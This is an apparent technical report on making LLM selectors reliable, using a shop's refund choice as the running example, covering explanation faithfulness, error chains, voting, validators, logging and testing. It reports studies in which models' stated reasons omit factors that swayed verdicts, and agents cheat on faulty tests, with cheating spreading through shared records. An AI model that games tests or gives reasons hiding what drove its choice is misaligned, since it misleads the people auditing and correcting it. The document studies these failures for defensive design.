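| Explanations produce gains of 11% to 37% | They contain real information about how models decide | Most of the predictors' errors remain |
| Models explain themselves better than other models do | They have some access to their own decisions | Another model's guess is nearly as good |
| Models often leave out a hint that changed the answer | The explanation is incomplete, but what it does mention may be true | The missing factor may be the one an auditor needs |
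| About 5% to 15% of explanations mislead every predictor | The large majority don't | Readers can't tell which ones do |

Both readings fit the data, and which one to use depends on what the shop does with the reasons. The optimistic reading is reasonable if the shop reads a thousand of them to learn which facts its selector usually relies on, and it can test what it learns by changing those facts. If one customer disputes a refusal, the sceptical reading is safer, because an average gain is weak evidence about a single explanation and a misleading explanation looks as convincing as the rest.

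### What a one-sentence reason can carry

The shop's `reason` field has room for the deciding fact and the rule that applies to it. A reason such as "The order is 34 days old, and R2 covers days 31 to 60" is useful because it implies something the shop can test, that any order in that range gets store credit. "Store credit is the fairest solution here" also passes the schema, but it implies nothing about other cases, so the shop can't test it.

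A one-sentence reason can't list everything that affected the choice. If a model tends to pick the first option on the list, its stated reason is unlikely to include that tendency. A customer's tone or spelling may also have affected the choice.

The closest evidence on such reason fields comes from *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026). Six models, run at temperature zero, compared two texts and returned a JSON object with the number of the better one and a brief reason. The texts were either answers to factual questions or short stories. The researchers attached false labels, such as a date of 1950 for one text and 2025 for the other, and then swapped them. They measured how much the swap changed the share of verdicts for the first text, and how many reasons mentioned the label.

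| Judge | Texts | Shift towards the "new" text, in percentage points | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |

A model's reasons can omit a factor that affected its choice or include one that had little effect. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories depended heavily on the date, but none of its reasons mentioned it. Qwen3 235B mentioned the supposed author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for verdicts on factual answers, although swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed those verdicts.

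The study used only 100 pairs of texts of each kind, and it counted mentions of the label in all the reasons, including those for verdicts the label didn't affect. Mention rates between 0% and 100% are therefore hard to interpret, but a large shift in verdicts with no mentions of the label is clear evidence that the reasons left out something that affected the choice.

The models in that study are old, and choosing the better story is more subjective than applying a refund rule. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested much newer models, but they studied explanations in general. None of these studies tested one-sentence JSON reasons from Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models, so the reliability of those reasons is uncertain, and the shop would have to measure it on its own cases.

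Asking for a reason can also change the choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky decisions, reports that most models chose more like an ideally rational decision-maker when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. They were often less rational when asked for a longer mathematical explanation than when asked for the short one. If the shop removes the `reason` field to make its tests cheaper, the selector it tests may behave differently from the one its customers deal with. The field's position also matters, because a reason written before the choice can influence that choice.

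### When the provider withholds the reasoning

Claude Fable 5.2 reasons before it writes the JSON object, so the `reason` field is a separate, later text. The shop can't read the original reasoning in full. According to *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's service returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers can only send back to continue a conversation. This is meant to prevent distillation, which is training another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. For Fable 5.2, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account. An outside auditor with the shop's complete records couldn't read the blocks, or use them to continue the conversation from an unlinked account.

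Developers can ask for a summary of the reasoning instead. That gives them more information than one sentence, but they can't check what it leaves out without the original. If Young's results for open models also hold for Claude, the lack of access to the full reasoning matters, because those models mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Even full access wouldn't always show what drove a choice, since the models in that study didn't acknowledge relying on the hint in their reasoning for about 30% of the answers it influenced.

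Asking Claude to copy its reasoning into the answer doesn't get around the restriction. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction" for requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the response. Common triggers include

- a section for thinking or notes that the model has to fill in before it answers
- a field for reasoning, thinking or a trace in JSON output or in the input to a tool
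- a request for the model's private notes or a running log of its reasoning
- a request for the reasoning word for word or in full.

The wording can also be in a system prompt or tool description, where a developer may overlook it. Developers can still have the model justify its answer briefly, cite the evidence for it or list what it did, so the shop's `reason` field should be acceptable if its description asks for one sentence on the deciding fact. A field called `reasoning` with the description "your complete thought process" may cause a refusal. This also affects older projects' prompts, because developers often added a reasoning field to improve the accuracy of models that didn't reason on their own.

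Anthropic doesn't recommend any other model for retrying these requests. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic's automatic switch to another model doesn't apply to this category either, so the shop gets the refusal and has to change its prompt.

The shop can still run counterfactual tests under the provider's restrictions, because these tests don't require access to the model's reasoning. For example, it can change the order's age from 34 days to 25, send the request again and see whether the choice changes to A.

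## What happens when one model's choice feeds other agents?

Suppose the refund selector wrongly returns C for the 34-day-old order. The payment software closes the case, a second model writes the customer a polite refusal, and a third adds "claim rejected, outside the refund period" to the customer's record. A month later, a model that issues goodwill vouchers reads the record and refuses the customer one. Every output is schema-valid, so no parser stops the error. The later models receive only the selector's decision, not the order's age.

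### Errors and variation along a chain

If a task takes *n* steps, and step *i* is right with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* independently of the others, then

P(every step is right) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*

If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time and the steps fail independently, all 20 will be right about 67% of the time (0.98<sup>20</sup>). For the whole chain to reach 98%, each step would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

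The same calculation applies to repeatability. If each step produces the same choice on two runs 98% of the time, both runs match at all 20 steps only 67% of the time. Runs can take different paths even with a single agent, as Yagubyan's 1,140 runs showed.

Steps in a real chain seldom fail independently. Suppose all 20 steps fail on the same 2% of cases, such as those with vague purchase dates. Then 98% of cases get through without an error. If no two errors fall on the same case, 20 × 2% = 40% of cases contain an error and 60% get through. So if each step is 98% accurate, the chain's accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Shared errors raise the chain's accuracy, but they make the remaining failures harder to catch because later steps are wrong about the same cases.

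The formula also ignores repairs. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, point out that an agent may adopt, revise or reject a wrong message, so the accuracy of each step doesn't determine the accuracy of the system. Let *q<sub>k</sub>* be the share of cases that are right after step *k*, *e* the chance that a step introduces an error, and *c* the chance that it corrects an existing one. Then

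*q*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *q<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q<sub>k</sub>*)*c*

If *e* is 2% and no step corrects earlier errors, 67% of cases are right after 20 steps. If each step has a 10% chance of correcting an existing error, 85% are right, and if the chance is 50%, 96% are right.

Later agents often fail to correct errors when they can't see the original facts. For *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that researched, analysed, wrote up and reviewed company finances, and planted 346 wrong numbers after the first step. In their example, a wrong figure for Boeing's costs becomes a growth rate, then a sentence about supply problems, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned. Without the source documents, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the last agent's. Without checks, 60.7% of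 the errors remained at the end, compared with 16.2% when ordinary code checked the numbers at each handover.

A reviewing agent doesn't reliably stop an error either. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that a planted error reached every agent in five of six multi-agent frameworks, including some with a reviewer.

### When a wrong acceptance spreads

Some selectors accept or reject other agents' work, and a wrong acceptance can change how agents behave on later tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, and only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only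 honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission had a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

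Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems, so the rates may not apply to refunds. But a shop that includes past decisions as examples in its selector's prompt runs a similar risk if one of them wrongly approved a refund.

### Voting among selectors

Instead of asking one selector three times, the shop could ask three different ones and take the majority answer. If each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

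*p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)

At 90% each, that is 97.2%.

This gain depends on the selectors making different mistakes. Suppose that in a share *ρ* of cases all three behave like copies of one selector, and in the rest they are independent. The vote's accuracy is then

*ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)(*p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*))

In this model, *ρ* is also the correlation between any two selectors' errors. At 0.5, the vote is right 93.6% of the time. At 1, it is right 90% of the time, and the shop pays three times as much for no gain in accuracy. Shared errors therefore lower the accuracy of a vote, though they raise the share of cases that get through a chain without an error.

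Leading models share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and the vote was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the vote was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 71% for the average model.

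Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, then

Effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 people. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. Some items were ambiguous, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall from the predicted accuracy.

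Other tests give similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models. Among the six leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within the same company. Adding five weaker open models, whose errors were quite different, raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the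 93.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

Letting the models discuss the case first can make the results worse. In *SLMJury*, no debate did better than its strongest member alone, possibly because a model that had been right switched its verdict after seeing a confident wrong one.

The shop can still use votes to decide which cases need a person. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% overall. The shop could send split votes to an employee, but some unanimous decisions would still be wrong.

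### The selection bottleneck

For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but in many cases the vote did not select it. Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, calls this the selection bottleneck: a diverse team produces better candidates, but the system benefits only if something can recognise them.

The argument rests on a simple model. Let *M* be the average quality of a team's candidates and *O* the expected quality of its best one. A selector's quality *s* is the share of the gap between them that it captures, so a random pick scores 0 and a perfect selector scores 1. The expected quality of the final output is

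*Q* = *sO* + (1 − *s*)*M*

Copies of one model produce nearly identical candidates, so the selector hardly matters and the output has that model's usual quality, *μ*. The diverse team does better only if *s* exceeds

*s*\* = (*μ* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

Suppose the shop wants a letter to an angry customer. Three models write letters that average 8, 6 and 4 points out of 10, so *M* is 6. The best of the three letters averages 9, because the weaker models sometimes write the best one. The threshold is (8 − 6) / (9 − 6) = 0.67. A selector with a quality of 0.8 picks letters that average 8.4 points. One with a quality of 0.5 picks letters that average 7.5, so the shop would do better to use the strongest model alone.

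Maryanskyy tested five arrangements on 42 open-ended tasks, including coding, ethics and summarising. Model judges compared each arrangement's output with the best answer from a run that used only Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.500 means the two were equally good.

| Team | How the team reached its answer | Win rate | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges selected one candidate | 0.810 | 0.611 |
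| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The three models voted | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A model combined all candidates (synthesis) | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges selected one candidate | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges selected one candidate | 0.929 | 0.726 |

The diverse team did well only when judges selected one of its candidates. With voting, it did no better than the baseline, and neither did three copies of Claude Opus with judges. Combining the candidates gave the worst results, perhaps because it diluted the best one and mixed in conflicting arguments. Maryanskyy hypothesizes that these differences explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether diverse teams help.

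The 0.810 win rate is probably too high, because the judges that selected the winning candidates also graded them. With judges not involved in the selection, the win rate was 0.611. Only two judges contributed to that figure, because Maryanskyy excluded a third that had called 99.6% of comparisons a tie. The order of the main results stayed the same, but the advantage over the baseline shrank by about two thirds.

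The threshold is less certain, and it depends on the team and the task. Maryanskyy estimated it at 0.567 in a pilot with eight tasks, but Kohli's figures give 0.16. Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and at least one was right on 94.9% of the items. To match the best judge's 71.8%, a selector therefore needed a quality of only (71.8 − 67.5) / (94.9 − 67.5) = 0.16. The majority vote also scored about 0.16, so it barely matched the best judge and missed most of the possible gain.

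For the refund selector, having more models propose answers won't help if the last step can't identify the right one. But since there are only three options and a written rule, code can often identify it.

### Who makes the final choice?

It makes sense to have a model make the choice itself when the options are hard to compare by rule, as with letters to customers, or when the purchase date is vague. In this design, "deterministic" can mean at most that the same request gets the same answer. Hosted services don't guarantee even that, and any variation in the choice passes to the next agent.

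**Fixed code can manage the process while models do the analysis.** *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes such a system for multiple-choice questions. One model splits the question into three sub-questions, three models from different companies each analyse one, and a merging model reads the analyses and returns an answer letter. Zhou and Chan call the system deterministic at the protocol level because the steps, routing and tie-breaking rules are fixed and the temperature is zero.

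This claim is narrower than it may appear, because a model still makes the final choice. Zhou and Chan acknowledge that hosted models can drift even at temperature zero, and their own baselines illustrate this. On the same 300 questions, GPT-4o mini scored 68.3% in one experiment and 69.7% in another, while Grok-2 scored 76.7% and 75.0%. They leave repeated trials of ORCH for future work. An optional router uses the models' past results to choose which one splits the question and which one merges the analyses, so the same question can go to different models later.

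The case for ORCH is accuracy.

| Questions | ORCH | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | 81.3% | 76.7% | 74.0% |
| Harder questions, ten options | 73.3% | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 94.0% | 44.0% | 39.7% |

The first gain over the best single model was not statistically significant, but the other two were. ORCH cost about three times as much as the vote and took roughly four to six times as long. The comparison also favours ORCH, because its models wrote analyses of about 500 words, while the models in the vote returned only an answer. GPT-4o mini's baseline score of 27.7% on grade-school maths suggests it had little room to work through the problems. Much of the gain may therefore come from written reasoning, which a single model could also produce.

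Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, leaves routing entirely to code. According to Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration*, a Python program picks the next task by priority, starts an agent for it and checks the result, for example by running tests. The same task list and agent states always lead to the same assignment, so developers can reproduce and test a scheduling error. The agents' work can still vary. The project adopted this design after a model managing 12 agents repeatedly stopped working and left them idle, though it has published no data on that run. However, someone has to define tasks clearly in advance, because the scheduler can't interpret a vague task or change the plan.

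**Code can also make the decision and leave only the explanation to a model.** *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines* (Guntupalli, 2026) describes a system that checks contracts against 25 rules by matching patterns in the text. A model then receives the findings, but not the contract, and explains them in ordinary language. The model can't add or change a finding. In the shop, two comparisons in code would choose B under R2, and the model would write the sentence to the customer.

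Here "deterministic" means that the same document, rules and software version always give the same findings. Guntupalli's abstract reports identical results over 100 runs on a set of 115 documents. The stress test described in detail is smaller. It ran 15 documents 20 times each, and all 300 runs matched. A model that did the whole job averaged 18.3 different outputs in 20 runs. Forcing a model's output into a JSON schema didn't solve this. At a temperature of 0.7, the model gave three different outputs in three runs for each of six documents.

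Ordinary code is expected to produce the same results on every run, including the same mistakes. On 85 synthetic contracts with known answers, the rules raised 14 false alarms and missed 5 clauses. For example, they missed a clause on lawyers' fees in two employment contracts because nobody had written a pattern for that wording, and they will keep missing it until someone adds one.

This design also helps auditors, because the log records the rule that the code applied. The shop doesn't have to infer the reason from a model's explanation. That explanation may still misstate the reason, but the error can't affect the decision.

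| Design | What makes the final choice | What "deterministic" covers | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as selector | A model | The answer to an identical request, if the server guarantees it | On a hosted service, the choice and the reason |
| ORCH | A merging model | The steps, routing and tie rules | The analyses and the choice |
| Code as scheduler | Code assigns tasks, and models do them | Which task runs next | The agents' work |
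| Code as decision-maker | Code | The findings | The wording of the explanation |

When the purchase date is vague, a model can estimate the order's age and code can then make the decision. This limits the model's influence to one value, but a wrong estimate can still lead to a wrong decision.

### A claim of zero variance

In *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, Drammeh (2025) makes a stronger claim for a chain in which models do all the analysis. The task was to recommend a fix for a login service that had begun to fail after an update. A small model, TinyLlama, either answered in a single call or was called three times, to find the cause, plan the repair and assess the risks. Each version ran 116 times. The three-call version scored 0.692 every time, and Drammeh concludes that it has "zero quality variance" and is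 ready for production.

The score combines three parts:

Score = 0.4 × validity + 0.3 × specificity + 0.3 × correctness

The three-call version scored 1.000 for validity, 0.557 for specificity and 0.417 for correctness. A program assigned these scores, and no human checked them. It measured specificity by looking for details such as version numbers and commands. For correctness, it counted the words shared with a reference answer and sorted the result into five bands. The recommendation "Never rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0" would score 0.75 for correctness even though it advises against the right repair, because it contains five of the nine words in the reference answer.

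Recommendations with different wording, or even opposite meanings, can therefore get the same score. Drammeh reports the scores but doesn't compare the 116 texts, so we can't tell whether they differed. They may have been identical, because every run used the same incident and the same settings, including a fixed seed. In that case, the 116 runs amount to a single observation. If the texts did differ, the constant score shows only that the program didn't detect the differences.

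The results suggest that splitting the task led this small model to give more specific advice, since the single-call version scored almost zero for specificity. They don't show that the system's recommendations would be repeatable or good on another incident. Even on the incident tested, the system scored 0.417 for correctness on every run.

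## How can a selector's decisions be checked and tested by machine?

Drammeh's program scored recommendations by counting shared words, so it could give a high score to advice not to make the right repair. A validator for the refund selector can do better, because ordinary code can compare each answer with the rules and purchase dates the shop has on file.

### Five checks on one answer

Suppose the shop adds an `evidence` field to its schema, in which the selector has to copy the words from the request that support its choice. For the 34-day-old order, it returns

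```
{"choice":"B", "rule_id":"R2",
 "evidence":"the order is 34 days old",
 "reason":"R2 covers days 31 to 60."}
```

The validator then runs five checks:

```
RULES:  R1: days 0 to 30   -> A
        R2: days 31 to 60  -> B
        R3: day 61 onwards -> C

check(raw_output, case):
  1. out = parse_json(raw_output)
       on error: reject "not JSON"
  2. if out does not fit SCHEMA:
       reject "breaks schema"
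  3. if out.choice not in case.available_options:
       reject "option not available"
  4. age  = case.request_date - case.purchase_date
     rule = RULES[out.rule_id]
     if age not in rule.days or rule.choice != out.choice:
       reject "rule does not support choice"
  5. if out.evidence is empty or not in case.text:
       reject "quote not found"
  accept
```

This output passes all five. Other answers to the same request would fail:

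| Answer | Check that rejects it | What passing that check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| "Here is the decision:" before the object | Parsing | Software can read the output |
| "store credit" in the `choice` field | Schema | The fields and values have the right form |
| B, when the customer has no account to hold credit | Option | The shop can carry out the choice |
| C under R3 | Rule | The rule covers the recorded facts and leads to this choice |
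| B under R2, with the quote "bought 34 days ago" | Quote | The quoted words occur in the request |

The option check is separate from the schema check because the available options can change between requests, while the schema stays the same. For example, the schema may still list a cost centre that closed yesterday.

The rule check takes the order's age from the database and ignores any age the selector gives. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies the same principle in software that blocks an agent's forbidden actions. The software relies on tool results and on what the user wrote, never on the agent's own claims.

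### What the rule check leaves open

Passing the rule check proves that the shop's rules permit the choice, but not that the stated reason caused it. A selector could pick B because the customer said store credit would be fine, and it would still pass all five checks if the order is 34 days old. Only a counterfactual test can detect this. The check also can't decide between two choices that the rules both permit. Under the faulty rules that put day 30 in both R1 and R2, it accepts A with R1 and B with R2.

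The code for the rules can also be wrong, especially if a model wrote it. *interwhen* (2026) has a leading model turn a written policy into checking code. One example is a function that takes the order number, the payment source and the refund destination, and runs before an agent cancels an order. Such code has to match the rule on every input, and every rule in the policy needs code.

Yu and colleagues found that models often fail to translate policies into rules correctly. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, but the model wrote a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that the agent needed for authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

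With the surviving rules in force, the share of the agent's database changes that broke company policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The 66.3% is based on a strict reading of when the agent needed the customer's confirmation, and a looser reading gives 36.8%.

Yu and colleagues also ran their rules over records of past conversations and found one rule that would have blocked 95.9% of an agent's calls to a tool in successful runs. The shop can likewise test its validator by running it on decisions that employees have already approved.

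For many decisions, nobody can write a rule that checks whether the choice was right. If a selector has to pick the better of two essays, code can confirm that it named one of them and quoted it accurately, but not that the essay is better, because there is no recorded fact to check that against.

A second model can check such cases, but it may be wrong too. When Jördening had one model check another's station matching, the second model rejected Lindau-Reutin as a match for Lindau-Reutin. *SOCpilot* (2026) checks proposed responses to security incidents with fixed rules, because a model judge would add another variable decision that someone would have to audit.

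### What a matching quote proves

Checking that each quote appears in the source can reject far more answers than checking values against a permitted list. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, had a model extract facts about some 410,000 species from short descriptions, with a quote for each value. Of 10.8 million candidate values, code rejected 9.46% because the quote wasn't in the description and 0.09% because the field or value wasn't on the permitted list.

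Some rejections may be mistakes. When Wang later searched the descriptions for the stored quotes, only 90.12% appeared word for word. Wang mainly blames the search, which didn't cover every field the model had quoted from. It also missed quotes containing quotation marks, because the database stored each mark with a backslash in front. The shop should therefore parse the JSON first and compare the quote with the exact text the model received.

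Even a genuine quote may not support the choice. If a customer writes "I don't want store credit", a selector that chooses store credit can quote "want store credit" and pass a check for exact quotation. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) therefore reports exact quotation separately from accuracy, and gives no quotation score if the model supplied no usable quotes.

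A person usually has to check whether a quote supports a value. Wang read 100 sampled quotes and judged that every one supported its value. This is encouraging, but Wang was the only reader, had built the system, and left safety-critical facts such as toxicity out of the sample.

### Valid JSON with nothing in it

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned logs of industrial shifts into summaries for the next crew. Every output was valid JSON and would pass a parsing check, but none met the data contract, which required certain sections to be present and filled in. If the list of pending tasks was empty, the crew couldn't tell whether no tasks were pending or the model had left them out.

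The developers checked whether each output field's value was already in the log. More than half were, including timestamps, entry numbers and severity levels. They used code to copy these values and used the model only for judgments, such as what type of event an entry described or whether a problem was still active. If the model returned a different value for a copied field, the code kept the original and logged the discrepancy.

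This change raised the share of outputs that met the contract from 0% to 47%. In every remaining failure, the operator had logged no system conditions. The developers then had code add an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 73% and finally 100%.

Microsoft tested the system on 15 synthetic logs, so real logs may cause other failures. The 100% result means only that every required section had content, and the model may still have misclassified events. The same division of work still suits the shop, where code can fill in the order number, purchase date and age, and the selector can return only what it has to judge.

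### What to log

If a customer disputes a refusal, the shop has to know exactly what the model received and returned. For every attempt, including failed ones, it should log

- the full prompt, with the options in the order the model saw them
- the model version that the service reported, and the date
- the settings that the software actually sent
- the raw output, before any repair
- the result of each check.

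Small gaps in these records can mislead an auditor. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 agent runs on invented financial cases. The logs showed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests had left the setting out. When the program couldn't find a permitted decision in an answer, it recorded the last decision on its permitted list, and the log didn't mark these cases. If the shop's parser did the same, an unreadable answer would be recorded as C and look like a deliberate refusal.

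*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends similar records for research. It cites a review that found 18 papers that had used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results.

### Replaying a decision

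"Replay" can mean several things. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, distinguishes four modes:

| Mode | What runs | What the shop could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same model, software and data | Whether the choice recurs under the same conditions |
| Mocked | The shop's software, with the model's stored answers | Whether new software handles old answers correctly |
| Semantic | A model that may be different | Whether its answers mean the same as the old ones |
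| Forensic | Nothing | What happened in the original run |

A mocked replay of the 34-day-old order always gives B, because the software reads B from the log. This reproduces the record but doesn't test the model, which might now choose C. The rest of the system may still fail during replay. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the software had stored answers for the model but not for the tools.

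To test the model, the shop has to send the request again with everything else unchanged, including the date, which is easy to overlook. If the software recalculates the order's age 30 days later, the order is 64 days old and C is the right answer. An exact replay also requires the same model weights, which a customer of a hosted service can't keep.

If the selector calls tools before it chooses, the shop should compare those calls as well. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. Some differences may be harmless, such as two lookups in reverse order, but others may mean the agent never looked up a relevant fact.

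### How retries distort the results

Retrying after a failed check produces more usable answers, but it can hide how often the selector fails. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, prompted nine models for JSON without constrained decoding and allowed up to three retries per step. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on all 475 first attempts but eventually produced valid output for 451 of those steps, so the final results alone would show a 95% success rate.

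All of Haiku's first attempts had code markers around the JSON. One other model also added markers, and removing them would have made only 48.0% of the two models' 681 marked outputs valid. Most of the rest had a field that was too long. The error message was only about the JSON, so the model got no feedback on the length limit until a later attempt. All 24 steps that ran out of retries failed on length. Verma suggests removing the markers before composing the error message, but hasn't tested whether this helps.

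Retries can also change which option wins. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that an attempt chooses option *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* the probability that such an attempt passes the checks. If the attempts are independent, option *i*'s share of the accepted answers is

*a<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* *v<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*

Suppose the selector chooses B (store credit) 60% of the time and C (refusal) 40% of the time for the customer who bought something "about two months ago". The schema limits the reason to 200 characters. Reasons for store credit always fit, but half of the reasons for refusal are too long. Among accepted answers, the limit raises B's share from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, although the length of a reason has nothing to do with whether the customer deserves credit.

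The shop should therefore report first attempts separately and compare the choices in rejected answers with those in accepted ones. It should do the same for retries after the rule check, because these retries protect customers from forbidden decisions but also hide the selector's error rate in the final results.

### A test protocol

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on web research and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many were sensitive to rewording. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

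They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key. A shop that writes its own test should have two employees agree on each right answer first. It could then proceed as follows:

1. Collect real requests and add difficult ones, such as orders at days 30, 31, 60 and 61, vague dates and missing dates.
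2. Send each request five times, at busy and quiet hours.
3. Send it with the options in all six orders.
4. Change a fact that should affect the choice, such as the order's age, and others that shouldn't, such as the customer's name or tone.
5. Calculate four separate scores from the first attempts.

| Score | What to count |
|---|---|
| Validity | Outputs that parse and fit the schema |
| Agreement | Pairs of identical requests that get the same choice |
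| Correctness | Choices that match the employees' answer, with invalid outputs counted as wrong |
| Faithfulness | Changed requests where the choice changes or stays the same as the stated reason implies |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping such scores separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. An average would hide serious faults. A selector with 100% for validity, agreement and faithfulness but only 60% for correctness averages 90%, the same as one that scores 90% on all four.

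If the shop counts cases where all runs agree, it must give every selector it compares the same number of runs, because each extra run is another chance for a disagreement.

### How many runs are enough?

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

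(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. For a shop with 10,000 requests a day, even a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects as well as how many patients it had. Similarly, 300 runs that pass the schema check can't be used to bound how often the selector chooses wrongly, because that check can't detect a wrong choice.

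The runs also have to be independent and resemble the shop's real traffic. Sending one request 300 times only measures how the selector handles that request. To estimate how often it chooses wrongly across customers, the shop needs 300 different requests drawn at random. If 5% of customers give a vague date, the sample will contain only about 15 such requests, and even if none fail, the upper bound on their failure rate is 18%. The shop should therefore test a larger sample of vague dates separately.

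### When to use code, abstain or ask a person

Code should make the decision whenever the rule check can work out the answer alone, such as when the purchase date is in the database. A model can still handle the part that requires reading. Jördening asked a model for the next train to Lindau-Reutin, and it picked one that left about four hours after he arrived at the station. He recommends having the model find all the trains that go there and letting code pick the earliest.

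**Abstaining** is right when the request lacks a necessary fact or the rules conflict, so the shop shouldn't count "Not enough information" as a format failure. Wang's model left 37.47% of the candidate values blank because it was prompted to leave a value blank rather than guess. The shop should report the abstention rate next to the accuracy on the remaining cases, since a selector that always abstains never makes a wrong choice.

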